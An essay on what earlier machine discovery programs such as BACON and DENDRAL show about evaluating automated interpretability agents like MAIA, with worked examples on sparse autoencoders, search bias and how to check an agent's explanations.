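# What earlier machine discovery systems teach about automated interpretability agents

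## How discovery systems and interpretability agents work

A discovery system is a program that generates scientific or mathematical hypotheses and tests them using data, experiments or proofs. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s. An interpretability agent is a related, more recent kind of AI system that chooses and runs experiments on a neural network, then explains in writing, usually in English, what some part of the network does.

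*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, observes that people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. A correct explanation of the network's inner workings could expose a biased rule of thumb, or deception, that its outputs don't reveal. But a wrong explanation can make a dangerous model look safe, and the survey lists this false confidence among the field's own risks.

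### The discovery loop

*Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) defines the task in general terms. The program gets data, some knowledge of the scientific field, and a space of candidate categories, laws or models, and must find candidates that describe or explain the data. The space is defined by a starting point and a set of operators, which are rules for making new candidates out of old ones. It is often far too large to search in full, so the program also needs heuristics (rules of thumb about where to look) and a rule for when to stop.

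In practice this comes down to a loop:

1. Take in a description of the data.
2. Propose a hypothesis.
3. Test it against data, in an experiment or by proof.
4. Score the result.
5. Keep the hypothesis, revise it or drop it, and go back to step 2.

The loop is simplest in some current programs for finding equations, which *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) describes. A language model proposes a few equations, and separate software, rather than the model, measures how well each one fits the data and how complicated it is. The program then gives the model these results and asks it for better equations.

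The systems that recur in this history fill in the steps very differently:

- DENDRAL (from the 1960s) worked out the structure of organic molecules from their chemical formulas and mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments.
- AM (1976) generated mathematical concepts by modifying small computer programs.
- BACON (late 1970s) searched tables of measurements for combinations of variables that stay constant.
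- Adam (2009), the first robot scientist, ran its own laboratory experiments on the functions of genes.
- Language-model agents (from 2023) propose hypotheses in ordinary language or code and call other software to test them.

Langley also emphasizes that discovery systems produce results in a notation scientists already use, such as equations or chemical structures, so that other people can read and dispute them. Interpretability has no settled notation, and its agents mostly write in English.

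### What there is to explain inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, its activity at that position, and it updates the list layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, and each part adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the activity *h* after layer ℓ is

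*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Because the components' contributions are added together, a researcher can examine what a single component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and each layer has several heads working in parallel. The best-known example is the induction head. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text and "Harry" appears again, this head attends to the word that followed the first "Harry" and raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

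An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the position's list of numbers into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and shrinks the result back. Researchers often trace factual recall to MLP layers, such as one that retrieves facts about Paris. A neuron is one entry in the longer list. The simplest neurons are easy to interpret. One might be strongly active on the word "blue" and nearly inactive otherwise.

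Most neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that the same pattern can arise in networks with more than enough neurons for their concepts.

Researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers, that they take to represent one concept. For example, adding the direction for refusal to a model's activity makes the model more likely to decline a request, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to. The model may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

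A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual instrument for finding features. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature's direction, each α is that feature's strength on the current input, and almost all the strengths are zero. The SAE in *Automating interpretability with agents* is applied to layer 20 of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and has a dictionary of about 16,000 features. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role in the model's behavior.

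A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one behaviour. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to predict "Mary" as the next word, and researchers have traced this behaviour to a particular group of attention heads. A unit is whichever part an explanation is about, whether a neuron, a head or a feature.

Four tools do most of the work on these parts. The examples are simplified.

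| Tool | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Reads off how much weight a head gives to each earlier position | At the second "Harry", an induction head puts most of its weight on the earlier "Potter" |
| Logit lens | Converts a middle layer's activity into next-token scores, as if it were the last layer | After "The capital of France is", "Paris" may lead several layers before the end |
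| Activation patching | Replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input and watches the output | Activity from the France prompt, put into a run about Italy, turns "Rome" into "Paris" |
| Steering | Adds a feature's direction while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted | A direction for standing by one's assessment makes a medical chatbot less ready to agree with a patient who plays down a fainting spell |

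Attention patterns and the logit lens can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Patching and steering give better evidence about causes because the researcher changes something and observes the effect. In causal tracing, a common form of patching, the researcher adds noise to the input until the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the clean activity of one layer at a time. The layer that best brings the answer back is the most likely place where the fact is stored. A steering direction often works less well on related tasks than on the examples it came from.

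### From one-shot labels to experiments

For years people interpreted neurons by inspecting them one at a time, which is impractical for a network with billions of parts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. An "explainer" model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a brief description of what the neuron fires on (summarised in Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). This is one-shot labelling, because the model sees the evidence once and cannot request more.

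The team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that a little over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 on the team's own measure, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

One reason OpenAI gave is that the labels describe which text a neuron responds to but not what the neuron does next. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and its label would be the same in both cases. Another reason is that a label can rest on a correlation that breaks on unfamiliar text. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them, a process similar to the discovery loop. OpenAI ended its summary with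 the hope that models will one day form, test and revise general hypotheses as human researchers do.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) distinguishes two claims that a neuron's label might express. The first is that the neuron fires on all text that fits the label and on no other text. The second is that the neuron carries the concept causally, so that interfering with the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Passages and activations can support the first claim, but supporting the second requires intervening on the neuron, which a one-shot labeller never does.

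One-shot labelling remained in use because it takes little compute, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended it from neurons to SAE features. A second line of work began to let the model choose its own inputs. In 2023, a group at MIT built an agent that probed unknown functions by sending them text and reading the outputs. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which added a library of tools and could process images.

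### One MAIA investigation

MAIA studies networks that process images, so its test inputs are pictures. The agent itself is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that takes both text and images. It receives a task, here to describe the visual concepts that most activate one neuron, and the documentation for a small software library. With that library it can:

- run the neuron on any image and get back the activation, with the responsible region highlighted;
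- fetch the 15 images from a standard collection, ImageNet, that activate the neuron most;
- generate new images from a written prompt;
- edit an image by written instruction;
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the hypotheses, to describe the results;
- log results for later, since anything it leaves out of the log is unavailable to later experiments.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA began with the ImageNet images that most activated it, which showed people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks. It hypothesized that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA could not tell from these images which hypothesis was right, because a picture of a man in a tie can also show his chin. So it generated a human face and edited it to add a bow tie, and the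 neuron's response increased. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA generating a bow tie on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the wearer matters.

MAIA is prompted to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis on its list. It then returns a description and a short label. The prompt includes "wheels on cars" as an example of a good label. The output doesn't record which hypotheses failed or how many images supported the one MAIA accepted, so readers have to find these in the experiment log.

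Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's labels by using them to predict which images would excite a neuron. Language models turned each label into prompts for images that should excite the neuron and images that should not, an image generator drew them, and the team measured the activations. They did this for 100 neurons in each of three networks. MAIA beat MILAN, an earlier one-shot labeller, on all three. But running experiments did not always give MAIA better labels than CLIP-Dissect, another method that runs no follow-up experiments. On the network ResNet-152, the "should excite" images made from MAIA's labels had an average activation of 3.50, against 3.37 for CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect's "should not excite" images also scored lower, 1.14 against 1.33, so its labels separated the two kinds of image slightly better. The same happened on a second network, CLIP. MAIA's "should excite"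 images were far ahead only on the third, DINO, where they averaged 1.93 against 0.44.

The comparison with human experts is mixed too. "On par with experts" is a fair summary of MAIA's results in one test but overstates them in another. For the first test, the team built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Judges who saw the correct description preferred MAIA's version to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to an expert's in 53%. In the second test, people read a description of a real neuron and tried to pick which of four sets of images activated it. On ResNet-152 they succeeded 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions and 85.5% with the experts', and on DINO 67.4% and 81.2%.

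MAIA's failures are more informative than its averages. In one run, it happened to generate an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any ImageNet image had, then stopped experimenting and reported a description that fitted that one picture. The prompt may have contributed, since its instruction to update hypotheses only when activations exceed those of earlier experiments favours a single high activation over a consistent but less striking pattern. The tools also make mistakes. For example, when the image editor removes the wrong object, MAIA can treat the faulty image as evidence.

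The team also tried other models in place of GPT-4V. Gemini 1.0 Pro's interpretation of the result for a picture of a dog on grass included an activation of 14.21 for a cat on grass, an image that nobody had generated. Current models are far stronger, but checking every result an explanation cites against the log takes very little work.

### Agents since MAIA

MAIA's design has lasted. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on its tool library and lets the agent write code more freely and reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. (Human experts with MAIA's tools took a median of seven rounds per neuron, and up to 39 on hard ones.)

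Other agents now do the same work on language models. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and explains the components of a circuit one by one. In each round it analyses the last results, writes three to five hypotheses and proposes the next experiments, with a reason for each. It can inspect attention patterns, run causal interventions and use a method related to the logit lens.

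These agents differ a lot in how much they start with. HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), receives a circuit that has already been located. It must assign each component a role, such as "aggregator", and describe the task the whole circuit performs. InterpAgent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), starts with less. It coordinates one sub-agent that extracts SAE features and another that explains them, and it is instructed to pick the feature with the largest effect. Some agents only send the model prompts and read its answers, without looking inside it. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for looking inside models have yet to give agents a clear advantage.

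### What to ask of an agent's explanation

Suppose an agent of this kind reports that a neuron detects bow ties. Someone who has to decide whether to believe it can ask, in this order:

1. What did the system have to look at? MAIA's first view of a neuron is its 15 strongest images from one collection, which show nothing of its weaker responses.
2. Which hypotheses could it state? MAIA's prompt asks for visual concepts, joined by "OR" if there are several, and a neuron that does something else has no natural entry.
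3. What does the English leave out? "Bow ties" is silent on how strongly the neuron responds and on what the network does with the response.
4. Whose discovery was it? People chose the neuron, built the tools and wrote the prompt with its sample answers.
5. How did the system test the hypothesis, and could the test have come out against it?
6. What does the score reward, and can a wrong explanation score well?
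7. How often have claims like this one held up when somebody else checked them, first for discovery systems in general and then for explanations of neural networks?

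## Checking what the system was given to look at

BACON is a good place to start, because anyone can follow its rules with a pocket calculator and see how much of a discovery comes from the choice of variables. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, set out three rules that the program applies to any two columns of numbers, X and Y:

- If X rises as Y rises, compute the ratio X/Y.
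- If X rises as Y falls, compute the product XY.
- If a column is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has that value.

The program treats a column it has computed just like one it received, so it can apply the rules again to its own results.

### Kepler's third law in three steps

Under Kepler's third law, D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit it. The table gives D as a multiple of the Earth's distance and P in Earth years.

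| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P². All four values of D³/P² lie within 0.15% of their average, so the program applies its third rule and proposes Kepler's law without having used any astronomy.

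BACON treats a column as constant if every value is within a set percentage of the average, called the tolerance. Schaffer (1993), in *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, points out that BACON's developers used a different tolerance in each of their three demonstrations on real data (7.5%, 15% and 30%). Each time, they set it just high enough for the program to find the law that scientists had historically proposed.

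With a tolerance of 35%, BACON would stop one step early on the four planets above and report that D²/P is constant. At 40% it would stop at D/P. The full program also looks for straight lines by checking whether the slope between neighbouring points stays constant. Here the slopes differ from their average by about 21%, so at the 30% setting BACON could report that a planet's period is a straight-line function of its distance. Adding Jupiter to the table pushes that figure above 40% and rules out the straight line, so the result depends on which planets are in the table as well as which variables.

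### An irrelevant column and a missing one

Suppose someone adds a column L, the number of letters in the planet's English name.

| Planet | L | D × L | D × L² | P × L³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 7 | 2.71 | 18.96 | 82.7 |
| Venus | 5 | 3.62 | 18.08 | 76.9 |
| Earth | 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 125.0 |
| Mars | 4 | 6.10 | 24.38 | 120.4 |

The number of letters in a planet's name, L, falls as its distance, D, rises, if we overlook the tie between Venus and Earth. So BACON computes D × L, which rises as L falls, and then D × L², whose values stay within 17% of their average. At a tolerance of 30%, the program would therefore accept the law that a planet's distance is inversely proportional to the square of the number of letters in its name. BACON reaches this law in two steps and Kepler's in three, so which one it reports depends on the order of the search. It would reject the letter law at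 a tolerance of 15%, or if the data included Jupiter, which has seven letters and a distance of 5.2.

Accidents like this are common in small tables. Four numbers can come in 24 orders, two of which steadily rise or fall, so a column unrelated to D has a 1 in 12 chance of lining up with it. With ten such columns, the chance that at least one lines up is 58%. With the six planets that Kepler knew, the chance for a single column drops to 1 in 360. Lining up only starts the search, which still has to produce a constant.

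Without D, if P is the only column left, BACON has nothing to combine it with and correctly reports nothing. If L is still in the table, the rules lead from P × L to P × L² to P × L³, which stays within 25% of its average and so also counts as a law at the 30% setting. Nothing in the output indicates that D, the variable that matters, is missing.

Some later programs could detect a gap of this kind. COPER, which Langley and Zytkow describe, used units of measurement to check whether its set of variables was complete, and searched for more if it wasn't. For example, metres and seconds cannot combine into a pure number, so a law of falling bodies needs a third quantity, such as an acceleration. Activity inside a neural network has no units, so interpretability agents can't use this check.

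### The objection that the data came ready-made

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) centred their case against BACON on the choice of variables. They argued that much of traditional AI starts from representations that people have coded by hand, and so skips high-level perception, their term for organising a mass of raw impressions enough to reason about them. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could do this work first and pass its results to a program like BACON. In their view, perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle, because what counts as a good representation depends on the context.

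Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, checked the objection against the historical record, and it mostly holds up. The first version of BACON found Kepler's law in a table of three invented planets, with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27. The developers said openly that they had contrived these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer adds that the same three points also fit

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

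and suspects that the developers set up the rules to find Kepler's version. This part of the criticism is weaker than it looks. Some quadratic passes through almost any three points, and this one gives Mercury a negative period, so a single row of real data would have eliminated it.

His other example is harder to answer. Light bends when it passes from air into water, and the ratio between the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction is constant. People took about fifteen centuries to find that the sine was the quantity to look at, but BACON.4 "discovered" the law from a table that already contained the sines. Its developers wrote that they "simply told the system to examine the sines". BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, whose ratio is the sine.

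Heeffer also looked at the data that people actually had during those centuries, the angles that Ptolemy published in the second century. For air and water they fit a quadratic perfectly:

r = 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*²

where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues. A program that fitted polynomials to Ptolemy's table would have found this formula and missed the sine law. The reason is that for every ten degrees of *i*, r grows by exactly half a degree less than it did for the ten before. Measurements don't behave like that. Heeffer's explanation is that Ptolemy adjusted them to an arithmetical scheme that Babylonian astronomers had used for their own tables. So the table contained a theory already, and the wrong one.

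BACON's developers did not really dispute that they had left this work out. *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (Downes) reports that Simon, one of the developers, said the BACON programs did not address where the data came from. *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* (Epstein) goes further, saying that with the right representation, discovery becomes "nearly effortless".

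### Two replies, and a test on other people's data

One reply is that BACON could create variables that nobody had given it. Langley and Zytkow's example is Black's law, which predicts the final temperature when two substances come into contact:

T = (c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂) / (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)

The M's are masses, T₁ and T₂ are the starting temperatures, and each c is the specific heat of a substance, the heat needed to warm a given mass of it by one degree. BACON.4 received the masses, the temperatures and the names of the substances, but no specific heats. It first worked out how the final temperature depends on the masses and starting temperatures when both containers hold water. When mercury or alcohol replaced the water in one container, several coefficients in the program's formula changed. Because a name cannot go into an equation, the program gave each substance a number copied from one of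 those coefficients.

At that point the number explained nothing, because it was defined to match the coefficient. But two other coefficients varied linearly with the same numbers, and so did the coefficients from a new round of experiments with mercury in the other container. The definition guaranteed neither result. The numbers were 1 for water, 0.456 for ethyl alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury, which are their specific heats relative to water.

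This answers part of the objection, because BACON.4 introduced a physical property that was in none of its columns and then tested it on data that could have refuted it. But people had decided that "substance" should be a column, picked the liquids and listed the values to try. Langley and Zytkow themselves say that the program ran through all the combinations mechanically and never chose an experiment based on what it had found.

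The other reply was an experiment on people. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 participants the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers represented, and recorded them as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their methods resembled BACON's rules, and Qin and Simon found no sign in the recordings of a special creative process in those who succeeded.

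Most of the participants failed, so the law isn't obvious from two bare columns. But the experiment also supports the other side. Four of the 14 found the law once they had the right two columns, so a good deal of what was hard for Kepler must have come before that point. Kepler wrote that the law came to him after seventeen years of work on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. He thought of it in March 1618, miscalculated, dropped the idea and returned to it in May. He also worked on other problems during those seventeen years, and Heeffer argues that he was looking for musical and geometrical proportions in the heavens, which is a different activity from scanning columns.

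Schaffer tested how well a program does on problems its developers didn't choose when it is given the right columns of data. He tried to collect every case in early volumes of the *Physical Review* where a scientist had proposed a formula relating two variables and printed the data as a table. He rebuilt BACON's basic method and fixed its settings before gathering 100 new cases to test it on. At a tolerance of 30%, the program proposed the scientist's own formula in 33 cases, a different one in about 31, and none in the rest. At a stricter tolerance of 7.5%, the first two figures fell to about 18 and 14, so the formulas it proposed were not much more reliable.

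So choosing the variables is a large part of discovery, but not all of it. Schaffer thought that earlier researchers had worried too much about searching through formulas. The scientists in his sample used only a handful of formulas, and the hard part was telling whether a fit was good enough to mean anything. Modern programs still need somebody to narrow the list of variables first, because most equation-finding methods struggle with more than a very small number, as Kramer and colleagues report.

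### The units that interpretability agents receive

Interpretability agents also start from units that somebody else chose, like the columns in BACON's table. MAIA starts with a neuron, HYVE with a ready-made circuit, and agents that explain SAE features usually with an already trained dictionary. If the network represents a concept in a way that no single unit tracks, the agent is like BACON without the column for D, and it may well find something that fits anyway.

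Whether SAE features are better units than neurons depends on how an SAE learns them. A standard SAE adjusts its dictionary to make this quantity as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding the activity)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term penalizes the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in the formula rewards a feature for matching a concept that the network uses.

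The second term can damage a feature that looks sensible. Barez and colleagues describe an effect called absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified in 2025. An SAE may have one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and both should be active on "short". If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the total strength is 2. The SAE can reduce the penalty without changing the error by tilting the "short" feature to point halfway between the two directions. That feature then rebuilds the same activity alone at a strength of √2, about 1.41, so the "starts with S" feature can stay off.

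An agent examining the "starts with S" feature would see it activate on hundreds of words beginning with S and label it accordingly. The label would be wrong for "short", and probably for other words that have their own features. Agents usually look at a list of the inputs that activate a feature most, which cannot reveal these exceptions because the feature doesn't activate on them.

Features also split as the dictionary grows. A small SAE might have a single feature for "bank", and a larger one might have separate features for investment banks and river banks. Barez and colleagues regard that as an improvement, but in other cases the new features only detect particular words. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether splitting ever produces features that cannot be divided further. They trained a second SAE on the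 feature directions of the first and found that many features split into others that also made sense. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from large SAEs into small ones and found that some carried information the small dictionaries lacked. Large dictionaries therefore capture information that small ones miss, but still contain compound features.

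Even at a fixed size, the dictionary isn't stable. If researchers train the same kind of SAE twice on the same data and change only the random seed (the number that determines its starting values), often fewer than half of the features are the same in both, according to Barez and colleagues. They connect this with the fact that several different sparse combinations can produce the same activity when feature directions are close to one another, so the activity alone doesn't determine which combination the network uses. Language models probably have many such directions.

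### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a more radical test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.) They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models of various sizes with random numbers, so the resulting networks had learned nothing from text. They then trained SAEs on the networks' activity, had a language model label the features, and scored the labels by how well they predicted when each feature would be active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

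A random network still turns different words into different patterns of activity, so an SAE can find directions that pick out particular words, and a labeller can describe those directions correctly. The labels can be accurate without describing anything the network learned in training. So a good explanation score is poor evidence that a feature is a unit the network learned to use.

Circuits have a related problem. To draw one, researchers often use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLP layers compute. Barez and colleagues report a test on an 18-layer model in which the transcoder's output replaced that of every MLP layer. The modified model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two match exactly on any one prompt by holding the attention patterns fixed and adding correction terms,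 but the corrections are a part of the computation that the features don't explain. An agent that receives such a circuit is explaining the modified model, and how well its explanation fits the original has to be checked separately.

### What can be said for SAE features

Defenders of SAEs have reasonable answers to some of this. Barez and colleagues note that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear from one seed to the next, while rare and context-dependent ones vary a lot. Broad groups of related features may also be more stable than their individual members. An explanation of a common, plain feature is therefore more reliable than the overall figure suggests. This is less reassuring for safety work, where the feature of interest may well be rare.

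Another answer is to give up the idea of a single correct dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend treating SAE features as one valid approximation among several, and judging each feature by what happens when a researcher intervenes on it. The researcher checks whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether anything else changes. A feature that passes these tests is useful for controlling the model even if another dictionary would have divided things differently. But the tests show only that a direction affects X, so they don't justify an agent's report that "the model has a feature for X", which is a stronger claim.

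Some researchers continue training the language model together with an SAE and force the feature directions to be at right angles to one another, so that each pattern of activity has only one description in terms of features. But the resulting explanations describe the retrained model, so anyone who wants to apply them to the original has to show that the two models work in the same way.

### Changing the units

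Someone with an agent's explanation in hand can repeat part of the work with different units and see whether the explanation survives.

| What to change | How | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Train a second SAE on the same data and look for a feature with nearly the same direction | The feature is an accident of training, or merely a rare one |
| Size or type of dictionary | Look for the concept in a smaller, a larger and a differently designed SAE | The concept has split, or other features have absorbed some of its cases |
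| Layer | Repeat the experiments on the layers before and after | The explanation holds for only one stage of the computation |
| Kind of unit | Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from the whole layer's activity | The feature misses cases that the layer does represent |
| The network itself | Run the same procedure on a copy with random weights; here a *good* score is the warning sign | The label reflects patterns in the text and nothing that the network learned |

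The probe is the most direct check for absorption. In the earlier example, a researcher would train it to recognise words that begin with S, then list the words on which the probe responds strongly but the feature doesn't. If "short" is on the list, and another feature active on that word points partly in the probe's direction, absorption is the likely cause. Barez and colleagues suggest that when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, a probe or another method trained on labelled examples may be more reliable than an SAE.

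If half of all features fail the seed test, a failure is only weak evidence against a particular feature, whereas a close match in a second dictionary is quite strong evidence for it. Some claims also don't depend on the test. If the agent showed that adding a direction makes the model refuse requests, that result holds whether or not another SAE finds the direction, because the experiment tested the direction itself.

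FAHRENHEIT, Zytkow's successor to BACON, is a useful model for the layer test. BACON treated any law it found as holding for every value of the variables it had tested. FAHRENHEIT also searched for the law's limits. It changed a variable in steps that doubled in size until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap between the last value that worked and the first that didn't. For Black's law with water at 30 degrees, it found that the formula held only when the mercury's initial temperature was between −18 and 142 degrees. An interpretability agent could do the same with layers, moving outwards from its assigned layer until its explanation stops predicting the results, then reporting the range of layers where it held along with the label.

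## Checking which hypotheses the system could state

BACON's three rules only multiply and divide columns. That is enough to find Kepler's law but not the quadratic that fits Ptolemy's refraction table, *r* = 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*², because no chain of products and ratios can subtract one term from another. The full program also looks for straight lines, so it could find the quadratic in two steps, by computing *r*/*i* and then detecting that *r*/*i* is linear in *i*. It would succeed on the same table of angles because it has a larger hypothesis language, which is the set of statements a program can propose.

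### Why a learner needs a bias

A language that can state anything does not solve the problem, as Mitchell (1980) explained in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner with such a language learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen unless it also has a bias. Mitchell used the word in a technical sense, not a moral one, for any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins).

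A small example shows the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know which pictures activate a neuron, and describes each picture by three yes/no attributes: whether it contains a bow tie, whether it contains a person, and whether the scene is indoors. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of picture. A concept is any choice of which kinds activate the neuron, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. The researcher tries three pictures:

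- a person in a bow tie, indoors: active
- a bow tie with no person, indoors: active
- a person without a bow tie, indoors: inactive

Five kinds of picture remain untested, and each may or may not activate the neuron, so 2⁵ = 32 concepts fit the results. For any untested kind, such as a person in a bow tie outdoors, 16 of these concepts predict that it activates the neuron and 16 predict that it doesn't. A learner without a bias can therefore only repeat what it has already observed. This is still true after seven kinds have been tested, because the two remaining concepts make opposite predictions about the eighth.

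Suppose the learner can state only conjunctions, which are statements joined by "and". Each of the three attributes must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, which gives 3³ = 27 concepts, and an empty concept that no picture satisfies brings the total to 28. Only two of these fit the three results: "bow tie" and "bow tie, indoors". Under both, the neuron stays inactive on every picture without a bow tie, so the learner has settled three of the five untested kinds and is undecided only about bow ties outdoors.

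Those three predictions are sure to be right only if the true concept is a conjunction. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so suppose this one responds to either bow ties or outdoor scenes. All three test pictures were indoors, so the results would have been the same, but two of the three predictions would be wrong.

A learner restricted to statements joined by "or" also has 28 concepts to choose from. Four of them fit the results: "bow tie", "bow tie or no person", "bow tie or outdoors", and "bow tie or no person or outdoors". The table compares the three learners on the untested pictures.

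| Untested picture | Any concept (32 left) | Only "and" (2 left) | Only "or" (4 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bow tie, person, outdoors | Undecided | Undecided | Active |
| Bow tie, no person, outdoors | Undecided | Undecided | Active |
| No bow tie, person, outdoors | Undecided | Inactive | Undecided |
| No bow tie, no person, outdoors | Undecided | Inactive | Undecided |
| No bow tie, no person, indoors | Undecided | Inactive | Undecided |

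The "and" learner and the "or" learner saw the same three pictures, and each settled exactly the cases that the other left open. The data don't favour either one. Someone who receives only the prediction "inactive without a bow tie" can't tell how much of it came from the pictures and how much from the word "and".

### What a system can state and what it tries first

The order of the search can also bias a learner, even one that can state all 256 concepts. If it tries the simplest concepts first, it would report "bow tie", the only single-attribute concept that fits the three results. If the neuron also responds to outdoor scenes, that answer would be just as wrong as the "and" learner's.

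When the next picture shows a person outdoors without a bow tie and the neuron responds, the simplest-first learner drops "bow tie" and eventually reaches "bow tie or outdoors", while the "and" learner has no concepts left. Further experiments can therefore correct a mistake caused by the order of the search, but if the language can't express the right hypothesis, they can only reveal the problem.

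An empty list means that either a measurement is wrong or the language is too small. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described the second problem as a fundamental difficulty for programs with a fixed language, because a program can't learn a concept it can't describe. They proposed a framework in which the program extends its own language, using several sources of knowledge to suggest additions. Gordon and desJardins treat the choice of a bias as itself a search.

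But many systems allow for errors in the data, so they never reach an empty list. With a tolerance of 30%, BACON would accept a law that fit several planets poorly. A program that allows exceptions can treat the outdoor picture as noise and keep the hypothesis "bow tie".

### A bias chosen on purpose

DENDRAL's developers deliberately chose a language that represents a molecule as a graph, with points for atoms and lines for bonds, and leaves out bond lengths and angles. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) gives an example of what this excludes. The same atoms can sit in two different arrangements around a double bond, forming different substances with the same graph, so DENDRAL cannot state which of them is in the sample. The chemists lost little by leaving out such differences, because a mass spectrometer is largely insensitive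 to them too.

Two more assumptions shortened the list of candidate molecules. The first was a list of about 20 arrangements of atoms that the chemists ruled out in advance as unstable. The second was a very simple theory of the mass spectrometer, in which every bond breaks, one at a time, and every resulting fragment shows up in the data. The effect on some amino acids was large:

| Amino acid | Structures the formula allows | Without unstable ones | Structures the program proposed | Rank of the correct one |
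|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 1st |
| Serine | 324 | 40 | 10 | 1st |
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | tied for 2nd |

The theory is much too simple for most molecules, but it suited amino acids, which have no long, unbranched chains of carbon and hydrogen. The team had started with amino acids because it already had their spectra from another project, so its early success was partly luck. Carl Djerassi, an organic chemist at Stanford, was impressed by the results but doubted the method. He suggested that the team try ketones, which a human specialist finds easy. DENDRAL needed a much better theory to handle them, and Djerassi supplied some of it.

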